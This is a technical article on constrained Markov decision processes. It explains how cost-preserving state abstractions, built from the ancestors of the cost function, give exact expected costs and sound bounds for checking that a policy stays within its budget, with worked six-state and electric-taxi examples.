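# Using abstract models to check that a planned policy meets its constraints

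## Constrained decision problems, policies and abstract models

In a constrained decision problem, an agent must choose a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, such as wear, fuel or the risk of an accident, within a limit. Planners (programs that compute what to do from a description of the environment) and reinforcement learners (programs that learn about the environment by acting in it) both face such problems. The description of the environment can be very large, and often most of it is irrelevant to the limit. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that can overheat. To keep the motor cool, the agent only needs to track how often the motor has run in the last hour. The place the arm is reaching for greatly affects the reward but has no effect on the temperature.

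An abstract model is a smaller version of a detailed model, made by treating groups of states as single states. Researchers have mostly used abstract models to save computation, by solving the small problem and applying its solution to the large one. Simão and colleagues instead compute the agent's behaviour in the detailed model, called the full model from here on, and use the abstract model only to test whether that behaviour stays within its limit. Understanding when this test is useful requires a few definitions from the theory of sequential decisions.

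### The decision process and its budget

The standard description of an environment in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). In its finite-horizon form it consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions,
- a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$,
- a reward function $R$, where $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$,
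- an initial distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and
- a horizon $H$, the number of actions the agent takes before the episode ends.

The word "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities given by the transition function depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting that gives, for each state $s$ and time step $t$, a probability $\pi(a \mid s, t)$ for every action $a$. In the textbook case of an endless process with discounted rewards and no constraint, one fixed action per state is enough for an optimal policy (Simão, 2023, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*). With a finite horizon, the best action can also depend on the time step, because an agent with one action left has no reason to prepare for later ones. When there is a constraint, an optimal policy may need to choose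 between actions at random.

The expected reward of a policy is the average, over everything that chance and the policy's own randomness might produce, of the total reward in an episode:

$$V_R^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has two further components, a cost function $C(s, a)$ and a budget $\hat{c}$. The expected cost $V_C^\pi$ has the same form as the expected reward, with $C$ in place of $R$. The problem is then to find

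$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi \leq \hat{c}.$$

Simão and colleagues scale the cost of a single step to lie between 0 and 1, so the budget lies between 0 and $H$. They call a policy unsafe if its expected cost exceeds the budget. A policy that is safe in this sense can still incur a large cost in some episodes. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) lists the expected-cost constraint alongside stricter ones, such as one that every possible episode must satisfy. The definitions here start from expected cost, as does the literature on abstract models for safety checks.

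A separate cost function lets the designer state the limit on cost directly, as a budget. If the designer instead subtracted the cost from the reward, they would have to choose how much weight to give it. For a robot that must cross the surface of Mars without an accident (Simão's example), this means deciding how many metres of progress one accident is worth, and a badly chosen number gives either a robot that crashes or one that hardly moves. The formalism also extends easily to several cost functions, each with its own budget.

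Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, because the most rewarding action may break the constraint if the agent always takes it but not if the agent takes it only some of the time. Without a constraint, an agent loses nothing by always taking a best action. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. McMahan reports that linear programming finds the best randomised policy under an expected-cost constraint in polynomial time, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

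### Occupancy

The definition of expected cost involves an average over whole episodes, of which there may be astronomically many. A much handier formula uses the policy's occupancy. Write $\mu_t(s)$ for the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The occupancy of a state and action at step $t$ is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action:

$$y_t(s, a) = \mu_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s, t).$$

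One computes these numbers forwards in time. At the first step $\mu_1(s)$ is simply the initial probability $\mu(s)$. At each later step, the probability of being in $s$ is the sum over all the ways of getting there:

$$\mu_t(s) = \sum_{s^\circ, a^\circ} y_{t-1}(s^\circ, a^\circ)\, P(s \mid s^\circ, a^\circ).$$

Now take the expected cost at a single step $t$. The agent pays $C(s, a)$ if it is in $s$ and takes $a$, which happens with probability $y_t(s, a)$, so the expected cost of the step is $\sum_{s,a} y_t(s, a)\,C(s, a)$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on each other as the steps of an episode do. Adding up over the steps therefore gives

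$$V_C^\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{s, a} y_t(s, a)\, C(s, a).$$

The expected reward is the same sum with $R$ in place of $C$, so two policies with the same occupancies have the same expected cost and reward. The occupancies also determine the policy wherever the agent has a positive probability of being. If the agent reaches state $s$ at step $t$ with positive probability, $\pi(a \mid s, t)$ is $y_t(s, a)$ divided by the total occupancy of $s$ at that step. Since expected reward and cost are both linear in the occupancies, a solver can treat the occupancies as the unknowns of a linear program and compute the policy from the solution.

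### Factored models

People rarely write down a large MDP state by state. In a factored model, a state is a list of values, one for each of several variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones, its parents. The transition function is then a product:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} P\big(s'[X_i] \mid s[\mathrm{Pa}_a(X_i)], a\big),$$

where $s[X_i]$ is the value of $X_i$ in state $s$, and $\mathrm{Pa}_a(X_i)$ is the set of parents of $X_i$ under action $a$. The product form rests on an assumption: once the current state and the action are fixed, the variables take their next values independently of one another. Rewards and costs can have a similar structure, as sums of small functions that each depend on a few variables.

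Simão (2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no variables. The second variable has two parents, the first variable and itself, so a table with four rows describes how it changes under a given action. The rows give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 that it takes the first of its two values. If the other two variables also have two parents each, twelve probabilities describe the action completely. Without this structure, the action needs a separate distribution over eight successors for each of the eight states, which requires 56 independent numbers. The difference grows quickly as variables are added.

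A factored model is also useful for checking a cost because one can see from the parents which variables affect it. On a poster, Simão and colleagues give the example of a taxi that must not run out of fuel. The state consists of the taxi's location, its fuel level and the passenger's position. Whether the taxi runs out of fuel depends on the first two. The passenger's position influences where the taxi drives only through the policy, since a sensible driver goes to where the passenger is waiting. Given the taxi's location, fuel level and action, the passenger's position does not affect the taxi's next location or fuel level. A model of the fuel risk can therefore leave out the passenger's position, although a good policy must depend on it.

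### Blocks and weighted averages

Leaving out a variable is one way to build an abstract model. The general construction starts from an abstraction function $\phi$, which maps each state of the full model to a state in a smaller set $\bar{S}$. The full states that $\phi$ maps to the same abstract state $\bar{s}$ form a block, written $\phi^{-1}(\bar{s})$. When $\phi$ leaves out the passenger, each block contains all the states with the same taxi location and fuel level, wherever the passenger is.

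The abstract model keeps the actions, the horizon and the budget. It also needs transition probabilities, rewards and costs of its own, and here there is a difficulty, because the states in a block may disagree about them. The construction in *AlwaysSafe* settles the disagreement by averaging. Each full state $s$ receives a weight $w(s) \geq 0$, and the weights within a block sum to 1. Then

$$\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} w(s)\, C(s, a),$$

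$$\bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a),$$

and the abstract reward $\bar{R}$ is an average of the same form as the cost. In the transition formula, the inner sum adds up the chances of landing anywhere in the next block, and the outer sum averages over the states from which the agent might have set out. The initial probability of a block needs no weights, since it is just the sum of the initial probabilities of its members.

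This definition does not specify the weights. An accurate average would weight each state by how often the agent is in that state when it is in the block, but that proportion changes with the policy and the time step, while the weights are fixed in advance. So in general the numbers in an abstract model depend on a choice of weights that may suit one policy and misrepresent another. If the blocks meet a certain condition, the choice does not affect the cost, and the small running example in Simão and colleagues' paper meets that condition.

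### A six-state example

The example has two variables, $x$ with values 0, 1 and 2, and $y$ with values 0 and 1, so there are six states. In state $s_{10}$, for instance, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and acts twice, so $H = 2$.

We assume the agent starts in $s_{00}$. Whichever action it takes first, it receives no reward, incurs no cost, and moves to $s_{10}$ with probability $p$ or to $s_{11}$ with probability $1 - p$. It then takes a second action. In $s_{10}$, action $a$ has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action $b$ has zero reward and zero cost. In $s_{11}$, action $a$ has zero reward and a cost of 1, and action $b$ has a reward of 1 and zero cost. The episode then ends, so it does not matter where the second action leads. In their experiments, Simão and colleagues set $p = 0.9$ and the budget to 0.1.

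The best policy for $s_{11}$ is plain, since $b$ is free and earns the full reward. All of the cost then comes from $s_{10}$, and with $\pi(a \mid s_{10})$ for the probability of choosing $a$ there at the second step, the expected cost is $p\,\pi(a \mid s_{10})$. Reward in $s_{10}$ comes only from $a$, so the agent should choose $a$ as often as the budget permits, which is with probability $\hat{c}/p = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. (The formula makes sense only if $p$ is at least as large as the budget. Simão adds the remaining case in the thesis: for a smaller $p$ no policy of this form can overspend, and the agent should always choose $a$ in $s_{10}$.)

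With these numbers the second step looks as follows.

| State and action | Reward | Cost | Occupancy at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_{10}$, $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 |
| $s_{10}$, $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| $s_{11}$, $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $s_{11}$, $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each cost by its occupancy and adding the results gives an expected cost of 0.1, exactly the budget. The same calculation for the reward gives 0.2. A deterministic policy that chooses $a$ in $s_{10}$ has an expected cost of at least 0.9, nine times the budget. The best deterministic policy within the budget therefore chooses $b$ in both states, and its expected reward is 0.1, half that of the randomised policy.

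The abstract model drops $y$. Its three states $\bar{s}_0$, $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ correspond to the three values of $x$, and $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ together form the block of $\bar{s}_1$. From $\bar{s}_0$ both actions lead to $\bar{s}_1$ with certainty, because $p$ and $1 - p$ add up to 1, so the model no longer contains $p$, on which the optimal policy depends. In $\bar{s}_1$, action $a$ has cost 1 and action $b$ has cost 0 whatever the weights, because each action has the same cost in $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$. The rewards differ between those two states, so the abstract rewards in $\bar{s}_1$ depend on the weights: $w(s_{10})$ for $a$ and $w(s_{11})$ for $b$. With equal weights the two actions have the same reward, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the reward for $a$ is nine times that for $b$. In both cases the model loses the fact that the better action depends on $y$.

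The three-state model is therefore a poor guide to earning reward. Its costs look sound, but the planner used the full model to compute the policy that needs checking. That policy chooses $a$ with probability 1/9 in $s_{10}$ and never in $s_{11}$. The three-state model merges these two states, so it allows only one probability of choosing $a$ for both. The question is what, if anything, we can learn from such a model about the expected cost of a policy that distinguishes between merged states.

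## When an abstract model gives the exact expected cost

The three-state model gives the exact expected cost of that policy. An abstract model does the same for any policy in any full model, provided that each block contains only states that are interchangeable with respect to cost. The proof first covers policies that act the same way in every state of a block, then covers all other policies.

### The condition on merged states

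Simão and colleagues state precisely what "interchangeable" has to mean. An abstraction $\phi$ is cost-preserving if, whenever $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar{s}'$ satisfy

$$C(s_1, a) = C(s_2, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

Two states may therefore share a block only if each action costs the same in both and has the same probability of leading to each block from both. (Their own term for such an abstraction is "cost-model-irrelevant".)

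The condition removes the difficulty with the weights, because an average of equal numbers is that number whatever the weights. For any state $s$ in the block of $\bar{s}$,

$$\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a) = C(s, a), \qquad \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The six-state example satisfies the condition, since $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ agree on the cost of each action and both actions lead from either state to the block with $x = 2$. Their rewards differ, but the condition does not involve rewards. It also requires only that merged states have the same total probability of reaching each block, so they may lead to different states within the next block.

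The condition fails if we drop $x$ instead of $y$. All states with $y = 0$ then form one block, in which action $a$ costs 1 in $s_{10}$ and nothing in $s_{00}$ or $s_{20}$. With equal weights, the average cost of $a$ is 1/3 in this block and in the block with $y = 1$. The best full policy chooses $a$ at the second step with total probability 0.1, so multiplying occupancies by average costs gives about 0.03 for that step, a third of the true cost. If the agent also chooses $a$ at the first step, where it costs nothing, the total comes to about 0.37. The true expected cost is 0.1 in both cases. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell which from the small model alone.

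Simão and colleagues adapted the condition from work on MDPs without a separate cost. Li, Walsh and Littman defined model-irrelevance in 2006, using the reward function where the condition here uses the cost function. It is one of their five kinds of abstraction, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes it as the kind that preserves the one-step model. Model-irrelevance is based on stochastic bisimulation, a notion from the theory of random processes for deciding when two states behave alike. Givan, Dean and Greig developed it for MDPs with rewards in 2003. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) contains an earlier version, which calls a partition of the states "homogeneous" if, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to any given other block.

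The condition on probabilities generalizes the older notion of lumpability for Markov chains. An MDP with only one action is a Markov chain, and the condition is then the classical test of whether the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution.

Requiring equal costs instead of equal rewards is a small change, but it allows larger blocks whenever rewards depend on more of the state than costs do. Model-irrelevance would put $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ in separate blocks because their rewards differ.

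### Policies that act alike throughout each block

Suppose first that the policy is block-constant, meaning that it gives the same action probabilities in all states of a block. It then corresponds to a policy $\bar{\pi}$ of the abstract model, with $\pi(a \mid s, t) = \bar{\pi}(a \mid \phi(s), t)$. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, using the cost-to-go $V(s, t)$, which is the expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the agent is in state $s$ at that step. It satisfies $V(s, H+1) = 0$, since no actions remain, and

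$$V(s, t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, t)\Big[C(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s', t+1)\Big].$$

The abstract model has a cost-to-go $\bar{V}(\bar{s}, t)$, defined the same way from $\bar{\pi}$, $\bar{C}$ and $\bar{P}$. The claim is that $V(s, t) = \bar{V}(\phi(s), t)$ for every state $s$ and step $t$.

At $t = H + 1$ both sides are zero. Now suppose the claim holds at step $t + 1$. Then $V(s', t+1)$ has the same value for all $s'$ in a block, so the sum over next states can go block by block:

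$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s', t+1) = \sum_{\bar{s}'} \bar{V}(\bar{s}', t+1) \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\bar{s}'} \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \phi(s), a)\, \bar{V}(\bar{s}', t+1).$$

The last equality is the second half of the cost-preserving condition. The first half gives $C(s, a) = \bar{C}(\phi(s), a)$, and the action probabilities are the same in both models because the policy is block-constant. So every term in the formula for $V(s, t)$ equals the matching term in the formula for $\bar{V}(\phi(s), t)$, and the claim holds at step $t$ too. Averaging over the starting states then gives the same expected cost for the whole episode in both models.

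Simão and colleagues use this result to conclude that if a policy computed in the abstract model stays within the budget there, it also stays within the budget when the agent follows it in the full model. They cite, instead of writing out the induction, Li and colleagues' proof that model-irrelevance preserves expected reward. The same proof works with cost in place of reward.

The induction depends on the policy being block-constant, but the policy that needs checking in the six-state example is not block-constant. At the second step, its cost-to-go is 1/9 in $s_{10}$ and 0 in $s_{11}$, so no single number for the block can equal both.

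### Policies that distinguish between merged states

For such a policy, the two models can still agree on the cost of the episode as a whole. To see this, it helps to work forwards with occupancies. Let $\pi$ be any policy of the full model, with occupancies $y_t(s, a)$, and add these up within each block:

$$z_t(\bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} y_t(s, a).$$

This is the probability that at step $t$ the agent is somewhere in the block and takes action $a$. Since all states in a block have the same cost for $a$, the cost comes out of the inner sum:

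$$V_C^\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{\bar{s}, a} \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} y_t(s, a)\, C(s, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{\bar{s}, a} z_t(\bar{s}, a)\, \bar{C}(\bar{s}, a).$$

The right-hand side is an expected cost in the abstract model only if some abstract policy has the numbers $z_t(\bar{s}, a)$ as its occupancies. We therefore need to check that these numbers satisfy the abstract model's flow equations. Under these equations, a block's total occupancy equals its initial probability at the first step, and the probability flowing in from the previous step at each later step.

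The first step is immediate, because $\sum_a z_1(\bar{s}, a)$ is the sum of the initial probabilities of the block's members, which is how the abstract model defines the initial probability of $\bar{s}$. For $t > 1$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_a z_t(\bar{s}', a) &= \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} \mu_t(s') \\
&= \sum_{s, a} y_{t-1}(s, a) \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a) \\
&= \sum_{\bar{s}, a} z_{t-1}(\bar{s}, a)\, \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a).
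\end{aligned}$$

The second line comes from the full model's forward equation by reordering the sums. The third line holds because the inner sum on the second line is the same for all $s$ in a block.

An abstract policy can now be read off, just as one recovers a full policy from its occupancies:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid \bar{s}, t) = \frac{z_t(\bar{s}, a)}{\sum_{a'} z_t(\bar{s}, a')}.$$

The induced abstract policy $\bar{\pi}$ can choose any action in a block at step $t$ if the agent is never in that block at that step. Its occupancies in the abstract model equal the $z_t$ at the first step, because the block probabilities are right and $\bar{\pi}$ divides them among the actions in the right proportions. By the flow equation, if they are equal at one step, they are also equal at the next. The induced abstract policy therefore has the same expected cost in the abstract model as $\pi$ has in the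 full one.

The formula has another form that shows where the block weights have gone. Since $y_t(s, a) = \mu_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s, t)$,

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid \bar{s}, t) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} \frac{\mu_t(s)}{\sum_{s'' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} \mu_t(s'')}\; \pi(a \mid s, t).$$

The induced policy averages the full policy's action probabilities, weighting each state by how likely the agent is to be there, given that it is in the block. The fixed $w(s)$ cannot provide these accurate weights. Under the cost-preserving condition, these weights affect the induced policy but not the abstract costs or transitions. Computing the induced policy of a given full policy exactly requires knowing how the agent moves among the states inside each block, which takes the full transition function, or at least the occupancies that follow from it.

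Simão and colleagues include the sums $z_t$ as extra unknowns in the linear program that computes the full policy. They remark that the abstract flow equation is redundant in this program if the full transition function is known. This follows from the derivation, because any $z_t$ that come from the occupancies of a full policy already satisfy the equation.

### Equal cost and unequal reward in the six-state example

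At the second step, the occupancies of the best full policy add up to 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 for action $a$ and 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for action $b$. The induced abstract policy therefore chooses $a$ in $\bar{s}_1$ with probability 0.1. Since $a$ costs 1 there, the abstract policy's expected cost is 0.1, the same as in the full model.

In the full model, this induced policy becomes a block-constant policy that chooses $a$ with probability 0.1 in both $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$. The table compares the two policies at the second step.

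| | Best full policy | Block-constant policy |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of $s_{10}$, $a$ (reward 1, cost 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Occupancy of $s_{10}$, $b$ (reward 0, cost 0) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Occupancy of $s_{11}$, $a$ (reward 0, cost 1) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Occupancy of $s_{11}$, $b$ (reward 1, cost 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Expected cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The block-constant policy loses 0.01 of reward in each state. In $s_{11}$, the agent sometimes takes the useless action $a$, which incurs a cost of 1 and forgoes the reward for $b$. This uses a tenth of the cost budget, so the agent cannot take $a$ as often in $s_{10}$, where $a$ earns a reward.

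No other block-constant policy does better. If $q$ is the probability of $a$ in both states, the expected cost is $q$ and the expected reward is $0.9q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$, so the best $q$ is the largest the budget permits, 0.1. The loss of 0.02 is small only because the agent is rarely in $s_{11}$. With $p = 0.5$ and the same budget, the best full policy has an expected reward of 0.6, and every block-constant policy has 0.5.

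The abstract model's reward figures are not reliable. With equal weights, the model gives every policy an expected reward of 0.5, but when $p = 0.9$ no policy within the budget can earn more than 0.20.

Together, the two proofs show that every full policy has an induced abstract policy with the same expected cost, and that every abstract policy gives a block-constant full policy with the same expected cost. The two models therefore allow the same range of expected costs, so checking the abstract model is enough to determine whether a budget is achievable. If no abstract policy meets the budget, no full policy does either, however finely it distinguishes between states. These results apply only to the expected total cost, and other measures of risk need a separate argument.

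### Choosing which variables to keep

Checking the condition pair by pair would mean going through the full state space, which is what the designer of an abstract model hopes to avoid. In a factored model, Simão and colleagues obtain a cost-preserving abstraction from the dependencies between variables alone, without enumerating the states. Start with the set of variables that appear in the cost function. Add the parents of every variable in the set, under every action. Repeat until a round adds nothing new. There are finitely many variables, so the procedure stops, and the result is the set of the cost function's ancestors, written $\mathrm{Anc}(C)$. The abstraction keeps the values of these variables and drops all the others:

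$$\phi_C(s) = s[\mathrm{Anc}(C)].$$

The repetition is necessary because a variable can affect cost after a delay. In the earlier taxi example, the taxi's location may not affect the cost of the current step, but it determines whether the taxi can refuel, which affects the cost of later steps.

Simão gives the full proof that this abstraction is cost-preserving. Take two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that agree on all the kept variables. Their costs agree because the cost function involves no other variables. For the transitions, write $K$ for the kept variables and $D$ for the dropped ones. The factored transition function is a product over variables, so it splits into two factors, and the probability of landing in the block with kept values $k$ is

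$$\sum_{s':\, s'[K] = k} P(s'[K] \mid s_1, a)\, P(s'[D] \mid s_1, a) = P(k \mid s_1, a) \sum_{d} P(d \mid s_1, a) = P(k \mid s_1, a).$$

The sum over $d$ runs over all values of the dropped variables, so it equals 1. This leaves a product over the kept variables, each depending only on its parents. By construction, the parents are also in $K$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree on $K$. So the probability is the same from $s_1$ and $s_2$.

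A dropped variable may depend on kept ones in any way at all. The construction only rules out influence in the other direction.

### The electric taxi

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to work through the whole procedure by hand. An electric taxi drives on a 3 by 3 grid and has to pick up a passenger without running out of battery. The state consists of the coordinates $x$ and $y$ (each from 0 to 2), the battery level (from 0 to 5), and a yes-or-no variable for the passenger's status. Four actions move the taxi up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the taxi gets stuck in traffic. The battery loses charge in both cases. Passing the charging station at (2, 2) restores it to 5. A fifth action lets the passenger get in or out, but only at (0, 0) and only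 with charge left. A taxi with an empty battery stays where it is permanently.

Schmidt and colleagues study the probability of running out of battery. To turn this into a cost function, we can assign a cost of 1 to every action taken with an empty battery. The function's only variable is the battery level. The next battery level depends on the current level and on whether the taxi is at the charging station, so the first round adds the taxi's coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The next coordinates depend on the current coordinates and the battery level, since the taxi cannot move with an empty battery. These variables are already in the set, so the second round adds nothing and the procedure stops.

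The passenger's status is the only variable left out. It depends on the other three, because the passenger can get in only at the pick-up point and only if the battery has some charge, but none of them depends on it. The passenger's status also doesn't affect which actions are available. That matters because Schmidt and colleagues let the available actions vary from state to state, and their models can group two states into one abstract state only if both have the same available actions.

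The four variables have 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 108 combinations of values. Dropping the passenger halves that to 54, which is a modest gain. (Schmidt and colleagues' model has 93 states, presumably because the taxi can never reach some combinations.) In general, dropping variables divides the number of combinations by the number of values those variables can take together, so if the passenger variable also recorded one of nine destinations, dropping it would divide the number by 18. The fuel taxi in Simão's thesis has such a destination, which the abstraction drops along with the passenger's location.

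The saving depends on the assumption that carrying a passenger doesn't affect how fast the battery drains, which could easily be false. If the battery drained faster with a passenger on board, the passenger's status would be a parent of the battery level, and the procedure would keep all four variables. Leaving the passenger out anyway would make the model's expected cost inexact.

### Smaller abstractions, and models that do not shrink

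Simão and colleagues note that their construction may not give the smallest abstraction that preserves cost. It keeps or drops whole variables, but a variable may matter only in some states. For example, the taxi's position doesn't affect cost once the battery is empty. The nine abstract states with an empty battery have the same cost for every action, and the taxi never leaves them, so they can be merged into a single block, which reduces the number of states from 54 to 46.

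More states can be merged when a taxi is about to run out of charge. A taxi with one unit of charge left at (0, 1) or (1, 1) will have an empty battery after any move, so these two states can also share a block. Schmidt and colleagues also contrast working with whole variables, as Simão and colleagues do, with working with particular values of them. Their own method groups states by conditions such as "battery at least 1 and both coordinates equal to 2". It often compresses the model much further, but it does not require exact agreement within a group, so the expected costs are no longer guaranteed to be equal.

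Dean and Givan's algorithm, from the 1990s, is an exact method for finding the smallest model. Given any partition of the states, it finds the coarsest homogeneous refinement, which is the subdivision with the fewest blocks that satisfies the condition on probabilities. To preserve cost, the starting partition groups states that have the same cost for every action. The algorithm then splits any block whose states differ in their probability of reaching another block under some action. Splitting one block can expose differences in another, so the algorithm continues until no block needs splitting.

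For the taxi, the starting partition has two blocks, one for states with an empty battery and one for all other states. The first split separates out the states from which the battery can run out in one step, and later splits work backwards from there. Two states that differ only in the passenger's status always stay in the same block.

Dean and Givan designed the algorithm to work on factored models without listing every state, and it can give a much smaller model than the ancestor construction, but it is harder to see why the result looks as it does. *An Analytic Characterization of Model Minimization in Factored Markov Decision Processes* criticizes the earlier algorithms in general for this, because their iterative nature obscures how the final partition depends on the original model. With the ancestor construction, an engineer can trace each kept variable back to the cost function and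 check each dependency against what is known about the machine. That may be worth some extra states when the model is used for a safety check. Finding a smallest model is also tractable only because the condition is exact. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) showed in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard.

Even the coarsest exact partition can miss obvious regularities. A taxi at (1, 2) and one at (2, 1) with the same charge are mirror images. The first reaches the charging station by moving right, and the second by moving up. The cost-preserving condition compares the same action in both states, and moving right has a different effect in each, so the two states can't be merged. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, identifies this as a general limit of merging states and describes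 abstractions that group pairs of states and actions instead. If nothing else in the grid breaks the symmetry, merging mirror images this way would reduce the 46 states to 31.

The benefit of any of these methods depends on the problem. At one extreme, the cost depends only on the action. In a three-state test problem from Simão and colleagues, staying put costs 0 and moving on always costs 1. The cost function contains no state variables, so the set of ancestors is empty and the abstract model has a single state. The expected cost is the expected number of moves. The rewards for moving differ between the three states, so the best policy still depends on the full model.

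At the other extreme, every variable is an ancestor of the cost function. In the paper's version of a standard gridworld problem, an agent crosses a 4 by 6 grid beside a cliff and incurs a cost of 2 in the cells next to the edge and 1 in the cells one row further away. The state consists only of the agent's two coordinates, and the cost depends on both. The ancestor construction therefore puts each state in its own block, which makes the abstract model identical to the full model.

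## What equal expected cost guarantees, and what it does not

When a cost-preserving abstraction does shrink the model, a designer can use the small model to find out which budgets are achievable at all. Let $m(\bar{s}, t)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards for an agent in block $\bar{s}$. It satisfies $m(\bar{s}, H+1) = 0$ and

$$m(\bar{s}, t) = \min_a \Big[\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a) + \sum_{\bar{s}'} \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a)\, m(\bar{s}', t+1)\Big].$$

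Averaging $m(\bar{s}, 1)$ over the starting blocks gives the lowest expected cost of any abstract policy. This is also the lowest for any full policy, because the two models allow the same expected costs. Replacing the minimum in the recursion with a maximum gives the highest expected cost. Every value in between is achievable. The agent can toss a biased coin before the episode to choose between a policy with the lowest expected cost and one with the highest, and some policy that randomises step by step has the same occupancies as this mixture. A budget is therefore achievable exactly when it is at least the lowest expected cost. In the six-state example, expected costs range from 0 to 1 in both models.

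The policy with the lowest expected cost picks one action for each block and time step, so it is block-constant. The dropped variables therefore cannot help the agent lower its expected cost, even if they help it earn reward.

The numbers $m(\bar{s}, t)$ can also prove that a budget is out of reach. The proof is valid if $m(\bar{s}, t)$ is no larger than the bracketed expression for every action. The cost so far plus $m$ at the current block then cannot fall on average, whatever the agent does, so the expected total is at least the average of $m$ over the starting blocks. For example, when the electric taxi is at (0, 1) with one unit of charge and ten actions to go, the first action empties the battery and each of the other nine adds a cost of 1. The lowest expected cost is therefore 9, and no policy meets a budget of 8.

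None of this involves the reward, so a taxi company can change its fares and keep the same model of battery risk. The full transition function matters only through the probabilities of moving between blocks. In the six-state example, the range of achievable costs is therefore the same for every value of $p$, but the cost of a particular policy can depend on $p$. For example, the policy that is best for $p = 0.9$ has an expected cost of $p/9$, whatever the value of $p$.

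### What one must know to check a given policy

The abstract model alone gives the exact expected cost of a block-constant policy. For a policy that varies within blocks, it also gives the exact expected cost if one knows the policy's occupancies in the full model, which determine the induced abstract policy. This is of limited use, because anyone who has those occupancies can multiply them by the costs directly. The occupancies must also be correct. Suppose a planner believes that $p = 0.8$ in the six-state example when $p = 0.9$. It will choose $a$ in $s_{10}$ with probability $0.1/0.8 = 1/8$ and calculate an expected cost of 0.1. Its figures satisfy every equation of the abstract model, but the policy's true expected cost is 0.1125, which is over the budget.

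Without the occupancies, the abstract model gives only a bound. One can obtain it by assuming that, whenever the agent is in a block, it is in whichever state of that block makes the policy most expensive:

$$U(\bar{s}, t) = \max_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s})} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, t)\Big[\bar{C}(\bar{s}, a) + \sum_{\bar{s}'} \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, a)\, U(\bar{s}', t+1)\Big],$$

with $U(\bar{s}, H+1) = 0$. The calculation uses the policy's action probabilities in each full state but no information about how the agent moves around inside a block. Working backwards from the last step shows that the true cost-to-go from $s$ at step $t$ is never more than $U(\phi(s), t)$, so this is a sound bound. A minimum in place of the maximum gives a lower bound.

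For the best policy in the six-state example, the upper bound is the larger of 1/9 and 0, or about 0.111. The budget is 0.1, so the policy fails the check, although its true expected cost is exactly 0.1. The abstract model alone cannot give a tighter bound, because $p$ could be 1, and then the cost would be 1/9. Tightening the bound requires data about how often the agent is in each state of the block.

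A more cautious policy can pass without any such data. If the agent chooses $a$ with probability 0.1 in $s_{10}$ and still never in $s_{11}$, the bound is 0.1. The true cost is then 0.09 and the expected reward 0.19, halfway between the 0.18 of the best block-constant policy and the 0.20 of the best policy overall. Not knowing $p$ lowers the achievable reward by 0.01 here.

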